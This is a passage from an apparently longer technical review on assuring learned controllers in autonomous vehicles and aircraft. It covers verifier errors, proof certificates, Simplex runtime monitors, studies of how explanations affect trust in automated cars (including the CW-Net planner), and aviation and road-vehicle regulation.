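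Rounding also makes it harder to judge verifiers. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the specification only within a small tolerance, so one verifier could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both answers counted as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that in 2026 the organisers ran each submitted input through a fixed version of standard software and applied the original limits. A counterexample whose output misses the required limit by no more than 0.0001 still earns full points, but it no longer counts against another verifier's proof. Borderline cases can still depend on the organisers' choice of software.

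### Errors in the verifier

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their answers are wrong. In the main part of VNN-COMP 2026, the organisers recorded these numbers of incorrect results:

| Verifier | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples | Problems solved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agate | 955 | 254 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 2,637 |
| nnenum | 58 | 1,378 |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 1,551 |
| ACT | 10 | 1,558 |
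| SobolBox | 2 | 559 |
| CORA | 1 | 1,776 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 3,164 |

The other five verifiers had none. The counts include cases where a verifier reported a violation but did not supply a valid input to show it, so they don't give the number of false proofs. Agate is an early version of an unfinished program. The competition could also miss false proofs on hard problems that few programs can solve, because if the right answer isn't known in advance, a false proof is discovered only when another verifier finds a counterexample.

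A *proof certificate* would remove the need to trust the verifier. The verifier writes down its reasoning in a form that a much smaller program can check. The earlier proof that the two-neuron controller's command u never exceeds 1, for x between 1 and 2, becomes a certificate with two cases:

- If the neuron is off, then 0.7x ≤ 1 and u = 0.7x. Together with u > 1, this gives 1 > 1.
- If the neuron is on, then u = 1. Together with u > 1, this again gives 1 > 1.

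For a larger network, the certificate lists all the cases and, for each one, the multipliers that make the inequalities add up to a contradiction. The checker only has to confirm that no case is missing and add up the multiplied inequalities, which it can do with exact fractions. It can do this without information about how the verifier chose the cases or found the multipliers.

Certificates can be very long, because a hard problem may need an enormous number of cases. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring certificates in the competition as a long-term goal. A certificate also doesn't protect against rounding errors in the deployed network, a faulty sensor or a wrong plant model.

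AI systems can now write machine-checked proofs about some ordinary software. Certificate checkers are ordinary software too, so AI could plausibly help prove them correct, but those proofs would not establish anything about a trained network's behaviour on the road.

### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers can also check the system while it runs. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats this as a practical complement to proofs where complete verification is infeasible. The usual design is the *Simplex architecture*, which *GURU* (2026) traces to Sha (2001). A learned controller operates the system while a monitor confirms that the system is safely inside a known boundary. Near the boundary, the monitor switches to a simple backup controller that engineers have verified.

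The backup controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps fighter aircraft from flying into the ground. Its backup performs one predefined manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and pulling up.

In the lane example, suppose an unknown network replaces the two-neuron controller, which becomes the backup. The monitor can enforce the control envelope from the earlier example, which keeps the next position, 1.2x − u, between −4 and 4. At x = 3.5, a command of −1 would take the vehicle to 5.2, so the monitor rejects it and uses the backup's command of 1, which takes the vehicle to 3.2. A vehicle that starts within 4 units of the centre therefore stays within that range, whatever the unknown network does.

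Prebet and colleagues tested this idea on their car-following problem. Their monitor compares where the two cars would stop if the front car braked as hard as possible and the rear car braked as weakly as the model allows. At 30 metres per second, the front car needs 56 metres to stop if it brakes at 8 metres per second squared, and the rear car needs 90 metres if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. The rear car therefore needs a gap of at least 34 metres, plus the distance it covers before it next reacts.

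In each of 1,000 simulations, the front car made an emergency stop, and the rear car started from a state where it could still avoid a crash. The learned controller alone crashed in 996 of them. The cars ahead had seldom braked hard during its training, so it had not learned to brake in time. The same network never crashed when a monitor overrode its unsafe commands, or when it was used with a *shield*, which picks the network's preferred action from those that pass the safety check. Either method raised the average reward from 5.44 to 16.47.

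The attraction of this design is that nobody has to understand the learned controller. It can have billions of parameters, unwanted cycles and no certificate, and engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof. In some versions, even the backup needs no proof in advance. The system can calculate and store a complete safe trajectory while it runs, then follow it if it can't find a new one. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that their version is safe and applied it to groups of F-16 aircraft. The neural networks sometimes gave unsafe commands, but the aircraft provably did not collide.

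This is a strong argument against relying on internal analysis for safety. For a car following another in one lane, a verifier took 3.6 hours to find 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs. These results only described the problem, which the monitor solves.

### What the monitor needs

A monitor needs a reliable state estimate. When the Delft drone's accelerometer gave false readings, a monitor that used the same estimate would have evaluated the wrong state. A reflected laser ray would hide a wall from both the controller and the monitor. If the error has a known limit, the monitor can allow for it. In the lane example, if the measured position can be off by up to 1, the monitor must reject any command with a predicted position beyond 2.8 instead of 4. If the limit is unknown, an independent sensor is probably the better protection.

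The monitor also needs a safe fallback at every moment. A monitor that waits until the vehicle is 5.1 units from the centre acts too late. For a car in a single lane, the fallback is to brake. In dense motorway traffic, or for a fast drone flying between trees, there may be no simple manoeuvre that is always safe. A spare copy of the learned controller cannot serve as the fallback because it has the same faults.

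The fallback may also keep the vehicle safe without getting it to its destination. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most existing driving monitors focus on collisions and road boundaries and do not check whether the car can still complete its trip.

False alarms can be dangerous, because a car that brakes for no reason may be hit from behind. A monitor that checks ten times a second and intervenes wrongly once in 10,000 checks would intervene needlessly 3.6 times an hour. Loosening the check reduces false alarms but leaves less time to respond to real danger.

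### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can also detect inputs unlike those in training. One common method is to train a network to compress and reconstruct familiar images. If the network reconstructs a new image badly, the system treats that image as unfamiliar and slows down or calls for help.

Engineers can use conformal prediction to set the threshold of such a detector so that, on average, at most 1 percent of new images of a familiar kind raise a false alarm. At ten images a second, a 1 percent rate still means about one false alarm every ten seconds. They can't set a similar limit on missed alarms, because that would require knowing what unfamiliar inputs will look like.

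One way to reduce needless stops is to wait for several alarms in a row. Păsăreanu and colleagues added a check to TaxiNet that looks for patterns of internal network activity associated with accurate estimates. Of their 11,108 images, 9,125 passed. When an image fails, the system takes another, and it stops the aircraft or enters a safe mode after a set number of failures. If failures were independent, five in a row would occur about once in 5,400 attempts, but a single cause such as low sun could spoil every image for minutes. Their analysis also assumes no distribution shift, so it can't show how well the check would work on unfamiliar images.

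A detector that flags unfamiliar inputs can raise false alarms and can miss dangerous inputs that resemble its training data. If a detector for the two-neuron loop is trained on starting points between −2 and 2, it may raise an alarm at 2.1, where the vehicle is in no danger. An alarm at 5.1 would come too late to help. The loop's unstable fixed points, at 5 and −5, are a better basis for setting the threshold.

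## What people and regulators take as grounds for trust

Because passengers don't see proofs and few read crash statistics, they judge an automated car by how it drives and by what they see on its screen and hear from its loudspeaker. Researchers have therefore tested whether explanations help people trust such machines, and the answer depends on the definition of trust.

### Trust and calibrated trust

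*Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* defines *trust calibration* as the match between a person's trust and what the system can do. *Reliance* means depending on the system, and people may rely on it heavily even when their trust is badly calibrated. To test whether an explanation improves calibration, researchers need to measure both how often people rely on the system when it is right and how often they overrule it when it is wrong.

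In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed right AI advice in 74.6 percent of cases when given written explanations, up from 69.9 percent without them. They overruled wrong advice in 37.7 percent of cases with explanations and 40.0 percent without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The share of good decisions rose, but the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong. Together, these two changes add about 3 good decisions per hundred if three-quarters of the advice is right, but subtract about half a good decision per hundred if only a quarter is right.

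An explanation can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), people judged how large a prediction model's error was. Some cases came with an explanation that a language model had written for that case, some with a "placebo" explanation written for a different case, and some with none. Accuracy was 45.0 percent without an explanation, 47.9 percent with a real one and 45.8 percent with a placebo, and none of these differences was significant. Average confidence rose from 3.81 without an explanation to 3.95 with a real one. It rose to 3.90 with a placebo, but that increase was just short of statistical significance.

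The position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people treat a fluent explanation as a sign of competence and follow the AI's recommendation even when it is wrong. It proposes making users check for themselves, for example by asking them "Why might this AI recommendation be wrong?" That may work for a doctor reading an X-ray, but a driver has only a second or two to answer.

### What passengers and drivers do with explanations

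In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) showed 232 people short videos of a simulated car in traffic. Announcements on the dashboard and over the loudspeaker stated the car's action and the reason for it. Each participant saw nine randomly chosen scenarios in three versions, with identical driving but different announcements. In one version the announcement was correct, for example that the car was braking for a pedestrian. In another the reason was wrong (a cyclist instead of a pedestrian), and in the third both the action and the reason were wrong.

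| Average response | Correct | Wrong reason | Wrong action and reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Satisfaction with the explanation (0–10) | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving (0–10) | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |
| Would rely on the car, not take control | 37% | 24% | 16% |

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that confidence in the driving fell although the driving was the same. But the fall could be reasonable. If the announcement reflects what the car's vision system detected, a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist has a fault that may matter next time. If a separate program composes the announcements, the same mistake is no evidence about the driving. The participants had no way to know which was true. (In fact the researchers had written the announcements.)

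The same study also found that, among scenes with similar perceived danger, participants were more willing to leave the driving to the car when the scene was harder to drive. This is worrying because hard scenes are often rare in training, so people should probably rely on a learned controller least in them. The participants were young, with an average age of 23.6, and they rated videos, so behaviour in a real car might differ.

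Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024), in *A Transparency Paradox?*, gave 39 passengers three rides of about four minutes each in a virtual-reality simulator. The car obeyed the traffic rules and avoided collisions on every ride. On one ride, the announcements used vague words such as "vehicle" and "road user", which would hide any mistake in recognising objects. On the other two, the announcements were specific, with mistakes in 1 of 22 on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. Anxiety on a seven-point scale averaged 2.81 with vague announcements, 2.79 with one mistake and 3.93 with twelve. Perceived safety was lower with twelve mistakes than with one, but neither specific ride differed significantly from the vague one on this measure.

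A manufacturer could therefore keep passengers calm by making the announcements vaguer, whether the car recognised nearly everything around it or only half. This may do little harm to someone in the back of a robotaxi, who can't take over anyway, but a remote operator or safety driver needs to know about the car's mistakes.

Drivers who must sometimes take control are an intermediate case. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes a simulator experiment with 64 people in which an explanatory display raised trust by more than 1.4 standard deviations over a basic display. Drivers did not take over significantly faster, but they steered more steadily, with 58 percent less deviation in the steering angle. The description suggests that the display may also have calibrated trust, but the researchers measured only takeovers and opinions and did not test whether trust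 matched the automation's reliability.

Explanations that help people drive more safely can also make them feel worse. *Information vs situation* describes an earlier experiment with a car that braked automatically. People drove most safely when the car announced both what it was doing and why, but this also caused more negative feelings. Drivers preferred to hear only the reason. The paper also describes an experiment in which people rated an automated car as trustworthy and safe regardless of how much feedback they received.

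Trust also changes with experience. In a simulator study by Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), *How Can I Trust You?*, drivers' trust dropped immediately when the automation failed, then recovered fully. Full recovery is reasonable after a one-off fault, but not if the fault is still in the network.

Experiments with robots let researchers observe reliance directly. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, supervisors worked on their own task while a robot worked nearby, and researchers measured how willing they were to leave it alone. Explaining the robot's expected behaviour helped offset the effect of its novelty. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, cite evidence that explanations can maintain trust in a robot that is not fully reliable. That trust can be harmful if it leads supervisors to stop watching the robot.

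### An explanation built into the planner

In most of these experiments, the explanation came from outside the controller. In September 2026, MIT and the driverless-car company Motional published CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), a method that takes explanations from the controller itself (Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*).

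Motional's original planner generates 146 possible paths for the car, scores each by how closely it resembles human driving, and picks the one with the highest score. CW-Net replaces the final scoring step with two new ones. If z is the planner's internal description of a path in its surroundings, then

c = C(z) and r = R(c),

where c is a list of eight or ten numbers and r is the path's score. Each number stands for a named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist", and the dashboard shows the numbers for the chosen path as percentages. In simulations on a standard benchmark, the car drove almost exactly as well as before.

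The score depends only on c, so these numbers cause the planner's choice. Kenny argues in MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* that this provides "certain guarantees around the explanations". Tomov (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, on Motional's website: "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it". Two of the three tests on Motional's private track don't fit that claim.

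In one test, the car kept stopping near parked vehicles. The driver blamed a passenger pickup zone, but the display gave a high probability for "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from the parked vehicles, the probability fell and the car drove on. This test used a different version of CW-Net, in which the concept classifier ran alongside the original scoring step without influencing it. The classifier's explanation still helped the driver better predict the car's behavior.

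In another test, the car stopped for a cyclist while the display showed the concept "close to cyclist" at below 1 percent. Kenny and colleagues later found that the planner received no data about cyclists and had chosen paths that would have hit this one. A separate emergency system had braked, so no concept triggered the stop. The display was useful because the expected concept was missing. Over time the driver noticed this and began to switch on self-driving at lower speeds. Among these studies, this is the clearest case of better-calibrated trust, because the driver became more cautious about an untrustworthy planner.

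In the third test, a car braked beside a traffic cone. The concept "Approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before each stop, although there was no vehicle ahead. When the team removed the cone, the car still stopped in the same place, which rules out the cone as the cause. To confirm that the concept caused the stops, the team could have held its value low and checked whether the planner still stopped the car.

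Even when the numbers cause the decision, their names can be misleading. On data kept out of training, the classifier's average precision was 23 percent, so more than three-quarters of its detections were wrong. A number labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" may respond to something else that often appears near stopped vehicles. MIT News describes a related problem in concept-based models called *information leakage*, where a model uses information that its named concepts don't cover. Five of the eight concepts in one version also describe the car's own motion, such as "stop" and "left". The scoring step could rely mainly on these, which would lead to explanations like "the car stopped because it chose a path classified as stopping" that are true but explain very little.

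Kenny and colleagues reply that inaccurate concepts are often the useful ones, because they show what the planner has not learned. The cyclist example supports this, but the user has to know which concept should appear.

They also tested the explanations on nine Motional employees and 30 members of the public, who watched recordings of the three track tests. The display improved understanding for eight of the employees and 27 of the members of the public. In an online experiment, 99 people watched clips from public roads in Las Vegas. One group saw the concepts, and the other saw only speed and steering data. On clips with surprising behaviour, the group that saw the concepts was better at predicting what the car would do, by 0.61 standard deviations.

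The group that saw the concepts was worse at explaining the car's behavior on ordinary clips, by 0.51 standard deviations. Kenny and colleagues report that this effect was not significant after adjusting for multiple comparisons. Without that adjustment the p-value would be about 0.01, so the display may well confuse people in routine driving.

A human drove in all the Las Vegas clips while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers picked stretches where the human's driving resembled the planner's odd behaviour on the track. Participants did not have to decide whether to take over. The experiment therefore measured how well people predict, and a person who predicts well can still react too late.

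Even with better concepts, a faithful explanation of a single decision can fail to show whether a vehicle will return to its lane. Suppose the two-neuron lane controller had a display that read "steering towards the centre". The display would be faithful at both 4.9 and 5.1 units from the centre, because the controller gives the same command for the same reason. Yet the vehicle at 4.9 units returns to its lane and the one at 5.1 never does, a difference that lies in the closed loop rather than in the single decision being explained.

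### What regulators ask for

Kenny and colleagues suggest that methods like CW-Net may prove essential for meeting regulatory standards. Regulators ask for explanations, but they give more weight to a documented development process, tests, and an argument for why this evidence shows the system is safe.

Engineers trace each requirement for ordinary aircraft software to the code that implements it, but they can't do this for a trained network, which has no line of code, and usually no single weight, for a requirement such as "stay near the centreline". The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore developed *learning assurance*, which its 2024 concept paper on machine learning sets out. Developers define the conditions in which the network will operate and show that their data cover them. They then document the training and verify both the trained network and the version that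 runs on the aircraft's hardware. EASA also asks them to quantify how well performance will carry over to new data. Formal methods can supply some of this evidence, but EASA does not require a proof in every case.

EASA defines explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results. Pilots and air traffic controllers need this information during operation, while engineers and accident investigators need it to find out why something went wrong. EASA's concept paper covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team, but not a network that flies without supervision. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal to turn this work into detailed specifications.

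The concept paper comes closest to addressing dynamics in its request for evidence of stability. But EASA calls a trained network stable if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. The two-neuron controller easily meets this definition, because its command never changes by more than 0.7 times the change in position, yet the vehicle at 5.1 is still lost.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan that sets no requirements of its own. It distinguishes systems whose training ends before approval from those that continue to learn in service, and it recommends gaining experience step by step, starting with less critical uses. It also relies on industry standards, mainly ARP6983/ED-324, a joint project of the standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE. Drafts of this standard describe a development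 process for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, with evidence about requirements, data, training and verification at each stage.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds guidance on AI to two older standards for road vehicles. One covers faults in a car's electronics and software, and the other covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the system isn't capable enough. Developers who follow ISO/PAS 8800 write an *assurance argument*, also known as a safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Each claim in it rests on evidence such as test results, analysis of the training data or monitoring in use. Developers can support a claim with a formal proof or an explanation method, but they may use other evidence instead.

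The UN's approach to automated driving also combines several kinds of evidence. Assessors audit the manufacturer's safety management and its safety case, and they test the car on a track and in real traffic. Manufacturers who use simulations must justify the simulator's accuracy. After approval, the manufacturer must monitor its cars and report safety problems. This approach suits a regulator that must assess cars from many companies with very different software, because none of this evidence depends on how the controller works inside.

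None of these documents requires an account of a controller's fixed points, cycles or regions of attraction. A manufacturer could include one in a safety case, and an assessor would have good reason to ask for one if the controller is recurrent. A general requirement would be premature, since nobody can yet produce such an account for a large driving network.

### Does trust need transparency?

Regulators who accept a safety case without an account of the network's inner workings have taken a position, perhaps unintentionally, in a philosophical dispute.

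Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) for using models that people can read directly. An explanation added to a black box afterwards must be wrong in some cases, because if it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. If the explanation is right 90 percent of the time, users can't tell which 10 percent of cases it gets wrong. Rudin also denies that readable models are usually less accurate, because when many different models fit the data about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple.

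That last argument relies on the fact that training can produce many different networks with equal scores, which D'Amour and colleagues treated as a danger. It is most convincing for tables of data with meaningful columns, such as a person's age and number of previous convictions, and much weaker for driving from camera images, where the input is thousands of pixel values and nobody knows a short rule that works.

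Engineers also argue for transparency because successful tests support predictions about similar cases, but predicting what will happen in a new kind of case requires knowing the mechanism. For example, a million successful runs of the two-neuron loop from starts within 2 units of the centre did not reveal the boundary at 5, which can be derived from the equations in two lines.

The philosopher Alex John London disputes that high-stakes decisions require knowing how a system works. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and that the mechanism of lithium, a standard treatment for bipolar disorder, is still uncertain. Doctors had good reason to prescribe both because the drugs had been shown to work. On this view, a carefully tested black box can deserve more trust than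 a readable model that performs worse.

Plausible mechanisms can also mislead. In the 1980s, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often precede sudden death. In a large trial, more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Readable controllers can mislead in a similar way. The published pendulum formula was easy to read but had a hidden cycle.

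Defenders of transparency can answer with aspirin's later history. Around 1980, when the drug had been in use for some eighty years, researchers linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children recovering from flu or chickenpox. Good results in most patients had not guaranteed safety in this group. But the example also supports London's position, since researchers found the link by comparing cases, without knowing the mechanism.

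Another argument against requiring transparency is that people are opaque too. A driving examiner doesn't inspect a candidate's brain, and drivers often can't say why they braked. The usual reply is that examiners already know a lot about people. Someone who stops for pedestrians in the test will almost certainly stop for one in a carnival costume, because human drivers understand what a pedestrian is, and nobody can assume this of a network. One response is that a whole fleet shares the same network, so engineers can gather far more evidence about how it drives than any examiner has about a candidate.

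The engineering argument shows only that someone has to understand the closed loop well enough to know where control is still possible. An engineer could have found the boundary at 5 from the steering limit and the vehicle's drift, without looking inside the controller, and a verified monitor could keep the vehicle within that boundary.

Most of the disagreement depends on how far operating conditions can differ from tested ones. A robotaxi that stays in one mapped city, avoids snow and stops when its sensors fail will mostly meet situations like those in its record. London's position is strong in this case, and a good crash record over many miles is better evidence than any explanation now available. A car that private buyers can take anywhere is a harder case, and so is a new version of the network on its first day. *Trust in automated vehicles* (Walker, Forster and colleagues, 2023) makes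 a similar point about drivers, whose trust depends on the range of situations they have experienced as well as how far they have travelled.

Engineers who rely on tests alone will have trouble measuring that range, because they have to know which differences matter to the network before they can decide whether a new situation resembles the tested ones. In CoinRun, the position of the coin turned out to matter, but testers would have to think of moving it. They can vary more conditions, and knowing something about what the network responds to is one of the few ways to find out which ones to vary.
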